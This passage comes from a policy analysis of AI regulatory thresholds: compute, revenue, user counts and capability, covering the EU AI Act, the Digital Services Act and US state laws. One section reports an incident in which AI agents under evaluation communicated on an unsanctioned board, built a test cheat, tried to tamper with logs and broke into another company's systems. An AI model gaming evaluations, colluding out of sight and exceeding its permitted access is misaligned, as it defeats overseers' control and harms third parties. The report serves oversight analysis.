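Smaller developers that would otherwise end up just above the 10^25 threshold therefore have the most to gain from staying below it. The models that Epoch estimates at 1.0 to 1.2 × 10^25 include Inflection-2, Mistral Large and Aramco's Metabrain, none of them from the largest labs. Such developers could cut the last few percent of training while losing little performance. There is no sign that these three did so, and their models' estimated totals are at or above the threshold.

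A company also pays much of the cost of compliance only once. The Commission lets a provider write one copyright policy for all its models, and notes that it may develop some safeguards once and apply them to each model. A developer that already has one model in the upper tier therefore saves much less by keeping the next one out of that tier.

Developers are also likely to outgrow the threshold much faster than banks. A typical bank needed about 15 months to grow from $10 billion to $11 billion. The compute of the largest training runs has been growing about 4.6 times a year, according to Epoch. At that rate, a developer's planned training compute would grow from 1.0 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in just over three weeks. Smaller developers grow more slowly, but few would want to stay at the threshold for long. Any clustering would therefore probably be brief and involve a changing group of companies.

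### What happens to a developer that gets caught?

A developer that trains a smaller model to stay below the threshold breaks no law. In the EU, its main risk is that the Commission designates the model anyway. A developer that crosses the threshold and hides it can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also designate the model, and the upper-tier duties then apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

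The threat of a fine works better against large companies because the maximum fine rises with turnover. If hiding a model saves €10 million and the Commission would impose the maximum fine, a large company risks losing more than a small one for the same saving.

| Annual turnover | Maximum fine | Chance of being caught at which hiding stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €15 million | 67% |
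| €1 billion | €30 million | 33% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | 3% |

Actual fines may be lower than the maximum, which would raise these percentages. But the table leaves out the damage to a company's reputation and the Commission's power to restrict or recall a model, which could cost a developer more than any fine.

The Commission's chance of catching such a developer is hard to estimate. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office expected its informal discussions with companies to intensify after August 2026, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The Office's first formal requests for information suggested that it expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the systemic-risk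 criteria, according to Mätzler. The Office also launched tools for whistleblowers and complaints, and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models.

Whistleblowers may be the greatest risk to a developer that hides its total compute. Outsiders can misjudge a model's compute by a factor of two, but the engineers who plan a run of 10^25 FLOP have to know how many chips it will use and for how long.

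## Does a fixed compute threshold keep its meaning as AI changes?

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP sorts models differently from one year to the next, even if every developer reports its training compute honestly. Developers train larger models over time, so the threshold covers a growing number of models that are well behind the frontier. They also learn to reach the same ability with less compute, so it misses a growing number of models that are as capable as some that were above it in 2023. It probably still catches the most powerful models, which is the main argument for keeping it.

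### More models above the threshold

In 2023 the largest training run on record, for Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or five times the EU's threshold. By 2025 the training run for xAI's Grok-3 had used about 46 times the threshold.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will be above fixed thresholds by the end of 2028. They used Epoch AI's database of notable models and worked in four steps:

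1. They projected the total compute that the world will use for AI. Past data implied growth of 6.3 times a year, and a separate forecast implied 3.4 times. They gave the second figure three times the weight, which comes to about 4.1 times a year.
2. They assumed that developers would spend 40% of this compute on training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to experiments and to answering users.
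3. They set the size of each year's largest model as a share of the training compute. In the past that share was mostly between 10% and 50%, and they expected more developers to work at the largest scale in future.
4. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017–2023, when models ten times as large received roughly ten times as much compute in total. Then they counted the models above each threshold.

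| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

On the median forecast, raising the EU's threshold tenfold would only halve the number of models it covers by 2028. A threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, much as indexing a bank threshold would keep it in step with the economy.

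The forecast counts a different set of models from the one the AI Act covers. It includes models released only in China, image and video generators that may not count as general-purpose, and models from before the EU's duties began. It leaves out models that other companies have modified so heavily that those companies become providers, and the database contains only notable models. The fourth step is probably the weakest assumption, because the data end in 2023, before developers began to put large amounts of compute into reasoning training.

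Nobody seems to have published a careful count for 2026 to check the forecast against. In April, the vendor Tech Jack Solutions published a news brief, *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* (2026), that attributed the count of 12 to Epoch AI. In May, its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) gave more than 30 but labelled the source weak. Epoch had already listed 33 models by mid-2025, so the figure of 12 can't be the full total and presumably covers a narrower group.

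If the count grew at a steady rate from 30 in April 2025 to the median of 165, it would have reached about 50 by May 2026. If it were growing toward 103, the bottom of the range, it would have reached about 43. "More than 30" is too vague to test either path. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the news service MLex that observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). That would put the total near or above the median path.

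### The same ability for less compute

Researchers call the second change a gain in compute efficiency, meaning how many times less compute a newer method needs to reach the same result. Patel and Han (2026) measured it in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text. They then trained many small models on different combinations of recipe and text and scored them on ten fairly easy tests.

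Over six years, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so it is reasonable to multiply them, which gives a combined factor of about 44, or roughly 1.9 per year.

Suppose that in some year a developer needs C₀ = 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that reaches a certain score on a difficult science exam. If efficiency improves by a factor g every year, the compute needed after t years is

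C(t) = C₀ / g^t

and it falls below a threshold T after ln(C₀/T) / ln(g) years. With T at 10^25 and g at 1.9, that is ln(4) / ln(1.9), or about 2.2 years.

| Years later | Compute for the same score | Above the EU's threshold? | What 4 × 10^25 FLOP would now achieve, in first-year compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 × 10^25 | Yes | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| 1 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | 7.6 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes | 1.4 × 10^26 |
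| 3 | 5.8 × 10^24 | No | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| 4 | 3.1 × 10^24 | No | 5.2 × 10^26 |

By the third year, a developer can build a model with the same ability, and presumably the same potential for harm, without entering the upper tier. The Commission could still designate that model, but the three US states have no such power. If an ability first needed 4 × 10^26 FLOP, the compute needed for it would fall below the states' 10^26 threshold after the same 2.2 years.

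The last column bears on the claim that the threshold catches too many models. A model that just crosses 10^25 FLOP in the fourth year is far behind the frontier, but it uses compute about 13 times as efficiently as one that did so in the first. The threshold covers more models because more developers can afford to train at that level, and the newly covered models are not getting weaker.

The rate of 1.9 is uncertain. If efficiency improved by 1.5 times a year, the ability in the example would stay above the threshold for 3.4 years, and at 3 times a year it would drop below after 1.3 years. Patel and Han's models used at most 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU's threshold. They suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which would make the true rate lower. Some design improvements work better at scale, which would make it higher. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in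 *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with invented numbers for a design called mixture of experts, which might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25. Patel and Han also measured only pre-training, and much of the recent progress has come later in development.

### Reasoning training and compute at the time of use

When legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to a joint post by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Developers have since added reasoning training, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and reinforcement learning adjusts it towards the methods that worked. This training has produced large gains compared with the compute it uses.

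| Model | Test | Before reasoning training | After | Extra training compute, as a share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o, then o1-high | Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 48% | 77% | Probably under 10% |
| The same pair | Hardest level of a mathematics test (MATH) | 50% | 95% | Probably under 10% |
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero | A mathematics competition (AIME 2024) | 10% | 71% | About 20% |

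The first two rows assume that OpenAI built o1-high from GPT-4o, an informed guess that OpenAI has not confirmed. The writers judged that spending the same extra compute on more pre-training would have changed GPT-4o's scores very little.

The EU and California count reasoning compute towards a model's total. But they count each operation equally, and an operation of reasoning training currently adds more ability than one of pre-training. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) cites estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A developer that pre-trained a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and spent another 10% on reasoning would finish at 8.8 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold. If the reasoning training were worth a 5-fold increase in compute, the model would perform like one pre-trained with 4 × 10^25.

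A comparison by writers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind found that reasoning compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four to five times a year. At that pace, a developer whose reasoning compute started at 10% of its pre-training compute would match it within five months. After that, its reasoning compute could not keep growing faster than its supply of chips. As reasoning takes a larger share of compute, its returns may also fall, which would bring the two kinds of compute closer in value.

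A reasoning model also uses more compute each time it answers, because it writes out intermediate steps first. Within limits, it does better when it writes more of them. Part of o1-high's advantage over GPT-4o came from these extra steps, so the table overstates the effect of training alone. Whoever runs the model decides how much compute to use on each answer, long after a regulator has classified it. Tools can also improve a model without more training. Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, makes a model a much better programmer by connecting it to software and databases. Training-compute thresholds don't reflect either kind of gain.

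Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked at AI progress in general and also found strong evidence of faster progress, driven by reasoning models, on three of the four measures of ability it tested.

### What the published loss figures add

Until recently, outsiders could only guess how much of a leading lab's progress came from pre-training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures for the company's pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers use this measure, known in a slightly different form as perplexity, to compare models and inform shared safety standards.

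The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and reasoning. For example, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability.

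*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to the figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

For a compute threshold, the cause of OpenAI's gains matters more than their speed. If OpenAI found much better methods, each operation now produces more ability, and the threshold misses more capable models. If it mainly trained much larger models, compute and ability are still rising together, and the threshold works as intended. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum post, that a delay explains most of the change. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and a large stock of unused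 compute within a few months. This plausibly combines both causes, and loss figures alone can't show how much each contributed. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test sample is small.

Broader measures of ability did not jump at the same time. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary, reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use extra output to work on a problem. If that is right, two models with equally good pre-training can differ in ability because one gains more from thinking longer.

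Data on open-weight models, which anyone can download, give a rough estimate of how much progress pre-training does not explain. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among reasoning models with equal pre-training loss, capability scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models.

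Pre-training loss would not be a complete replacement for compute. Kaplan, who published the equivalent curve for Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica, citing a follow-up from Anthropic, adds that a limit on pre-training would push labs to get more out of reinforcement learning. Loss also varies with how a developer splits text into tokens, so regulators would find it harder than compute to compare between companies.

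### Is compute still good enough as a first filter?

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for a model's abilities and an even cruder one for its risk. They argue that a compute threshold should only pick out models that deserve a closer look, and that evaluations of each model's abilities should then decide which safeguards it needs. Compute suits the first step because developers can estimate it before training, outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it, and it rises with cost, which spares small developers. Capability tests are a better guide to risk, but nobody can run them before the model exists.

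Their argument was partly a reply to a 2024 paper by Sara Hooker, which questioned compute as a proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could soon be obsolete. Other critics think compute fails even as a filter. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a newsletter essay from spring 2024, points out that banks generally want more assets, whereas AI developers want to use less compute because it costs money. According to the essay, regulators have two bad options. If they keep raising the threshold, it covers only the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller companies soon build equally capable models below it. If they leave it alone, it eventually covers much of the industry.

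Caputo (2025) writes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that although the EU can also classify a model by its capabilities, regulators first have to know which models to test. That is manageable while a few well-known companies lead the field. If reasoning methods let many more companies build advanced models, he argues, regulators would in practice rely on the compute threshold more than the law's word "presumed" implies, just as the threshold became less accurate.

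A first filter should be judged mainly by the dangerous models it misses, because closer study will clear any harmless models it includes, but nobody will study the dangerous ones it leaves out. The two thresholds now in use perform differently on this test. Outside estimates put GPT-5 well above the EU's threshold but only about halfway to the 10^26 line in the three US states. Even if the true figure were twice those estimates, the model would only just have reached that line. The US line therefore probably misses a leading company's flagship model, which makes it inadequate as a first filter.

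Some of Heim and Koessler's supporting claims hold up less well. They recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much and, apart from one small robotics model, at most about 14% in the cases they knew of. R1-Zero's reasoning training took about 20%, and the share has been rising, so the EU was right to count later training as well. They also thought developers would find it hard to get under a threshold without making a weaker model. That is true with the methods available at any one time, but it becomes less true over the years a law is in force.

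The critics have been wrong on some points too. Developers learned to use compute more efficiently, as the Hyperdimensional essay expected, but the leading ones used the freed compute for larger runs and more experiments. When Caputo wrote, several labs were reportedly getting disappointing returns from larger pre-training runs, but OpenAI's loss figures for 2026 suggest that this was temporary. His point about reasoning models has held up better.

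On balance, a compute threshold is still useful for finding the most capable models if it is set well below the frontier, but it is increasingly unreliable for other purposes. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind similarly expect the most advanced abilities to keep appearing where developers use the most compute, but they recommend adding capability tests and considering rules for applications or whole companies.

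### Where the EU review stands

Heim and Koessler explain why a regulator could reasonably move a compute threshold in either direction. Regulators might lower it because AI development has become more efficient, so less compute now produces the same ability. They might raise it if models just above it prove to pose little risk, if it covers too many small developers, or if society gets better at withstanding attacks that use AI. The right direction depends on whether the upper tier is meant to hold every model above a certain level of danger or only the newest and least understood ones. The AI Act's wording about "high-impact capabilities" does not make clear which is meant.

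Under Article 51 (European Commission's online edition), the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the threshold as technology develops. In February 2026, reviewing the threshold was among its priorities for the year, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The same note listed work on the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside, but it was unclear whether that work would be dropped for the whole year.

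Bertuzzi reported that by April, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the compute threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. The July amendments to the Act left the threshold at 10^25.

Leaving the threshold unchanged would add to the workload of the unit that evaluates models. Stan reported that the unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, and the median forecast is 165 models by the end of 2028, or more than four per person. The actual workload will be lighter, because some models will have been withdrawn and one company's models often share the same safety work. But raising the threshold without better capability criteria would leave more of the efficient, smaller models for the Commission to find on its own.

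## What happens at the edge of thresholds based on users or revenue?

Unlike training compute, which describes a model, revenue and user numbers describe a company or service. They don't go out of date when training methods improve, but they are weak evidence of what a developer's models can do. The EU has used a user threshold since 2023, and companies and regulators there have disagreed by tens of millions over how many users a service has. Neither number helps with a model that a developer uses only in-house.

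### What the two numbers stand for

A revenue threshold is mainly a proxy for a company's ability to pay. Much of the cost of a safety framework or an audit is fixed, so the $500 million threshold in California, New York and Illinois spares small developers a cost that large ones can afford. Revenue is also a rough indicator of how widely customers use a company's products.

A user threshold is a proxy for the number of people a service could harm if it failed or misled them. Toner and Fist's summary of a series of expert workshops on how to define frontier AI lists a model's integration into society as one possible criterion, based on the EU's user threshold.

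Investment does not count as revenue, so a young laboratory can raise billions of dollars and train a model as strong as its rivals' before it has much to sell, and still stay out of the heavier state tier. A retail group with a large but unremarkable customer service model can end up in that tier. The states limit this second mistake by counting revenue only for developers that also have a model above 10^26 FLOP.

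Ownership matters too, because the state laws count affiliates' revenue. The retail group's sales count if it owns 80% of a laboratory, but probably not if it owns 30% and outside investors hold the rest. Cases in between are harder, such as a minority investor that also supplies all the laboratory's chips and appoints some of its directors.

### A developer that passes $500 million in June

Suppose an independent developer with a model above 10^26 FLOP earned $300 million in 2026. In January 2027 it earns $60 million, and its monthly revenue then rises by $10 million every month. Its revenue for the year reaches $400 million by the end of May, passes $500 million on about 27 June, and totals $1.38 billion by the end of December.

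| Date | Revenue in the preceding calendar year | Large developer? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | $300 million | No |
| 27 June 2027, when this year's revenue passes $500 million | $300 million | No |
| September 2027, when it releases a stronger model | $300 million | No |
| 1 January 2028 | $1.38 billion | Yes |

The developer can release its September model with only the basic transparency report. By the time it has to publish a safety framework, it will be earning $170 million a month, or about $2 billion a year. A developer that passed the threshold in February would have more than ten months before the heavier duties began.

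The delay gives the company time to prepare, but it makes the threshold least accurate for the companies that grow fastest. It also means that a company whose sales collapse keeps the heavier duties until the next January.

Revenue is harder to window-dress than the balance-sheet snapshots of the largest banks because it adds up over a whole year. A developer heading for $510 million could still put off signing a $20 million contract until January, but that would only delay crossing the threshold by a year and would add to the next year's revenue. By June, the developer in the example earns $20 million in less than a week, so few fast-growing companies would be close enough to the threshold in December for this to work.

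### How the EU counts 45 million users

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines. Its strictest tier starts at an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. Services in this tier must assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, undergo independent audits, give researchers access to data and pay the European Commission a supervisory fee. The Commission has fined X €120 million, Temu €200 million and AliExpress €550 million.

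Every platform publishes its own user count every six months. The Commission can designate a service using that figure, another figure it requests, or any other information it has. A service that drops below the threshold leaves the tier only after an uninterrupted year below it, according to the text of the law in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

There is no binding method for counting users. The Commission published guidance in 2023 and may adopt a formal method, but it had not done so when Marie-José Garot of IE University reviewed the case law. In *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)*, Garot explains that a user is anyone exposed to content on the platform, even without registering, clicking or buying. Platforms should avoid counting the same person twice and exclude bots where they can. The shortest visit that counts can last from 3 to 45 seconds, depending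 on the service.

These choices matter a great deal near the threshold. A site operator quoted by Brussels Signal (2025) said that it could not recognise returning visitors who browse in private mode, so its count might be up to three times the true number. If such a site counts 90 million visitors, it has between 30 million and 90 million users, a range that includes the threshold.

The online fashion shop Zalando took the problem to court. It sells its own goods, which the DSA's platform rules don't cover, and goods from outside sellers, which they do. Zalando estimated that about 30 million people a month used the outside sellers' part of the site, based on that part's share of sales. The Commission counted all 83 million visitors. The EU's General Court ruled for the Commission in September 2025. Both kinds of goods appeared on the same product pages, and Zalando could not tell who had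 seen which, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025). Zalando has appealed.

The court accepted that some platforms would overstate their user numbers under such a broad definition, but it did not object because designation depends on passing a threshold, not on the exact figure. That is reasonable for a service with 159 million users, but not for one with 46 million, where a small overcount determines whether the heavier duties apply.

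Meta and TikTok had more success with a related complaint. The Commission had calculated their supervisory fees with a common method for counting users, which it attached to each fee decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union announced that the General Court had annulled the decisions because the method belonged in a separate legal act, but had kept them in effect for the time being. Garot reads the rulings as obliging the Commission to adopt one method for both fees and designations. The Commission has appealed. Brandstätter and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in February, in *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers*, that it had put off setting out the method.

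The fee also rises with the number of users, so even a platform far above the threshold has a reason to report a low figure.

### Services close to the line

The European Commission listed 28 designated services on 6 November 2026. Most of the user figures come from the companies themselves. A few services near the threshold, or in dispute about it, show how much the count can vary.

| Service | User figures for the EU, per month | Status in November 2026 |
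|---|---|---|
| Telegram | 41 million, reported in 2024 | Not designated |
| XNXX | 45 million | Designated |
| LinkedIn | 45.2 million logged in; 132.5 million visits without logging in | Designated |
| Roblox | 46.6 million | Designated |
| WhatsApp (public channels) | 51.7 million | Designated in January 2026 |
| Pornhub | 26.6 million by its own count in early 2025; above 45 million according to the Commission | Designated |
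| Stripchat | Just under 20 million by its own count in late 2024 | Designation ended in May 2025 |

Telegram has come closest to being accused of avoiding a threshold. It reported 41 million users for the six months to February 2024 (Cyprus Mail, *EU in touch with Telegram as it nears criterion*, 2024). Outside data then suggested that it had 50.7 million monthly Android users in seven of the 27 EU countries (BNN Bloomberg, *EU builds case to place Telegram under stricter content scrutiny*, 2024). The Commission's research centre began to check Telegram's figure (Engadget, *EU officials believe Telegram lied about user numbers to skirt regulation*).

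Both figures could be right, because the DSA does not count people who only exchange private messages, and much of Telegram's use is private messaging. WhatsApp entered the tier only because of its Channels feature, which broadcasts to the public (Lacourt, 2026, *European Commission designates Whatsapp as a VLOP under the DSA*). More than two years after the check on Telegram began, the Commission had not designated it.

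Definitions alone don't explain the adult sites' figures as easily. Heise online's *Digital Services Act* reports that XNXX's stated EU audience fell from 77 million one August to 46 million soon afterwards, and that observers thought the sites' figures were far too low. Audiences seldom shrink by 40% in a few months, so a new way of counting seems a more likely cause. XNXX was still above the 45 million threshold, but Pornhub reported a figure well below it. The Commission replaced that figure with its own finding that Pornhub exceeds the threshold. Pornhub's challenge to its designation is still pending.

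The DSA record points more to honest disagreement over how to count users, combined with a strong incentive to choose the lower of two defensible numbers, than to deliberate evasion. It doesn't prove that any service cut or disguised its audience to escape the DSA, and platforms publish too few figures near 45 million for the kind of clustering test that worked for banks at $10 billion.

The Commission can also be slow when the figure is not in doubt. In February 2025, WhatsApp reported that its channels had 46.8 million users. The Commission designated it 11 months later, and the company then had four months to comply.

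### Which part of ChatGPT crossed the threshold?

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Its operator, OpenAI, has until January 2027 to comply. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users of the search function in the EU, about 3.5 times the threshold. It had earlier declared 120.4 million, also far above the threshold, according to Digital Watch's *EU considers classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA*.

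It was unclear what kind of service ChatGPT is. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT can search the web but often answers without doing so, and the Commission calls it a "hybrid service". Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, points out that a conversational service is now in a category that previously held only Google Search and Bing.

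The 159.1 million are only some of ChatGPT's users, and most people experience it as a chat, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the decision does not seem to separate chat from search, so it is uncertain how far OpenAI's new duties extend to conversations that involve no search. They think the chat could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess along with those of search. A chatbot with just as many users but no web search might not fit the category.

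The user threshold works fairly well for the harms it was designed for. OpenAI must now examine ChatGPT's effects on elections, minors and mental health, which all grow with the size of its audience. The danger that someone uses a model to design a weapon doesn't grow in the same way, because one user is enough. A user count would also be hard to apply to models that other companies build into their own products, since the developer may not know how many people use those products.

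### Regulating the company instead of the model

Some scholars want the law to target large developers directly. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest case for this. Dean Ball is a policy researcher who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

Arguments for thresholds based on users or revenue start with the weaknesses of compute thresholds. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini beat many larger models at mathematics and programming, yet it almost certainly would have fallen below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the California bill vetoed in 2024. Measuring compute will also get harder. Regulators would have to decide whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, whether training ever ends for a model that keeps learning after release,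 and whether a second model inherits a regulated model's status if the developer trains it cheaply using a better design the first model invented. Different states may decide differently, and developers could exploit the gaps.

Their second argument is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer may guard an important algorithm badly and lose it to a foreign government, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It may run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold. It may own one capable model that lacks knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker one that has it, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone.

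Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers, since a widely used AI system needs constant monitoring against new attacks. US regulators approve drugs one by one, because a pill that has left the factory does not usually become riskier through anything the company does later. But a bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank is badly managed, so regulators supervise the bank itself.

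A spending threshold could, for example, cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Lawmakers could choose another amount, count only spending on compute, or combine spending with a compute threshold. The duties could range from disclosure to inspections as strict as those at nuclear plants. A covered company would report on its riskiest work at regular intervals, so nobody would have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one.

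Spending is a better proxy than revenue for this purpose. It covers labs that rely on investors' money and excludes retail groups with modest AI budgets. Counting planned spending also removes most of the year's delay. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such a threshold to need revision less often than one based on compute, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

But spending is also hard to count. A company that buys $900 million of chips and uses them for four years could report $900 million in the first year or $225 million in each. A laboratory may get computing time from a shareholder at half price, so its spending would understate the computing it uses. The sample definition also covers only research aimed at abilities comparable to typical human cognition, which is open to argument in a way that megawatts and total assets are not.

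### The small laboratory with a strong model

One objection is that companies would split up to avoid the threshold. A developer could spread its research budget over several subsidiaries, each below $1 billion. Toner and Fist give a precedent from finance: when US institutions had to report transactions above $10,000, many people broke large payments into smaller ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to look through such arrangements, for example with the common-control tests in banking law. They add that a sham division would be easy to spot because there are so few companies at the frontier. US banking supports their argument, since a banking group can't escape the $10 billion threshold by dividing into smaller banks.

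That answer deals with bad faith, but it does not help with a company that really is small. Suppose a few senior researchers leave a large developer, find independent investors, and use the methods they already know to build a strong model for $250 million. Nobody controls both companies, and nobody is hiding anything. Four hypothetical developers show how the tests differ.

| Developer | Revenue | AI research spending | Largest model | Heavier state duties? | $1 billion spending test? |
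|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established developer | $4 billion | $6 billion | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Yes |
| Young laboratory, no main product yet | $40 million | $1.4 billion | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | No | Yes |
| Independent spin-off | $20 million | $250 million | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | No | No |
| Retail group | $30 billion | $400 million | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes | No |

The spending test classifies the second and fourth developers better than the state laws do, but both approaches miss the spin-off. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover the spin-off, although it would also cover the retail group.

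The problem is likely to grow. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 1.9 a year, as in the pre-training estimate used earlier, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $15 million in three years, even if chip prices stayed the same. Reaching a new ability first will probably still cost billions because it takes so many experiments, but matching it later will not.

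Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that if dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, regulating large companies would be necessary but perhaps not adequate, and they "do not have any very good answer" for the rest. They suggest heavy public investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. Strict controls on owning or using powerful models might also follow, but Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that these would harm personal liberty and doubt that they would work without close cooperation between countries.

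The proposal is therefore persuasive for risks that arise inside the largest developers, but weak for the spread of dangerous models. A law could cover both by applying to any developer that exceeds either a spending or a compute threshold. The heavier state duties instead apply only to developers that exceed both.

### Models with no customers

Developers often use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Such a model has no outside users or sales, so it would count as zero under a threshold based on its own users or revenue. The state laws require large developers to assess the risks of internal use, but they define "large" by the company's revenue. The young laboratory in the table could run its best model in-house for a year and have few duties under those laws beyond reporting incidents.

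In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks by itself. METR and the safety group Redwood Research investigated.

Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours they developed a cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 700 of them joined the attack. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by noze, adds that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages,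 and that their apparent motive was to learn how the scoring worked.

OpenAI's technical report found that a research model available only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role. The model had no customers, yet it helped to harm another company. A rule based on its number of users would have missed it.

OpenAI is far above the states' revenue threshold, so a company-based rule would have covered the work. The incident supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's point that a developer's conduct matters as well as its products, but it leaves open the question of small developers. A laboratory with $40 million in revenue could have the same kind of failure in the same kind of evaluation, and the state laws would not require it to publish a plan for preventing such failures.

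Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU AI Act can apply to models that a company never releases. She considers the question especially important as companies use AI to build better AI, since much of that work happens internally.

The Act's duties fall on providers that place a model on the EU market, and the Act generally exempts research and testing before that point. But its recitals, which guide interpretation, exempt a provider's own model only if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and if the use does not affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a company's commercial products might fail the first condition. The argument for applying the duties looks weaker for a model still under test, as in the Hugging Face case, unless the developer also relied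 on it for its ordinary work.

If the Commission takes the broader view, the 10^25 threshold would apply to in-house models as well as released ones. But without sales or users to draw attention to an in-house model, the Commission would learn of it only from the developer's notification or a whistleblower.

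## What happens at the edge of thresholds based on capability or harm?

A threshold based on what a model can do would cover an in-house model with no customers and a small laboratory with a strong model, both of which revenue and user counts miss. It is also closer to the harm that regulators want to prevent than a count of chips or dollars. But capability is much harder to measure. Developers estimate it with tests that have sizeable errors, and the developer that would bear the extra duties usually does the estimating. In two recorded decisions, a company took the more cautious side without a law requiring it. In another case, a company publicly reported a result as below the threshold but privately treated it as close to a tie.

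| What the line describes | Example | Who decides first | When the answer is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured in one incident | The developer, as a forecast | Only after the harm |
| Capability | A model that could significantly help a novice make a weapon | The developer, from tests | Rarely, near the line |
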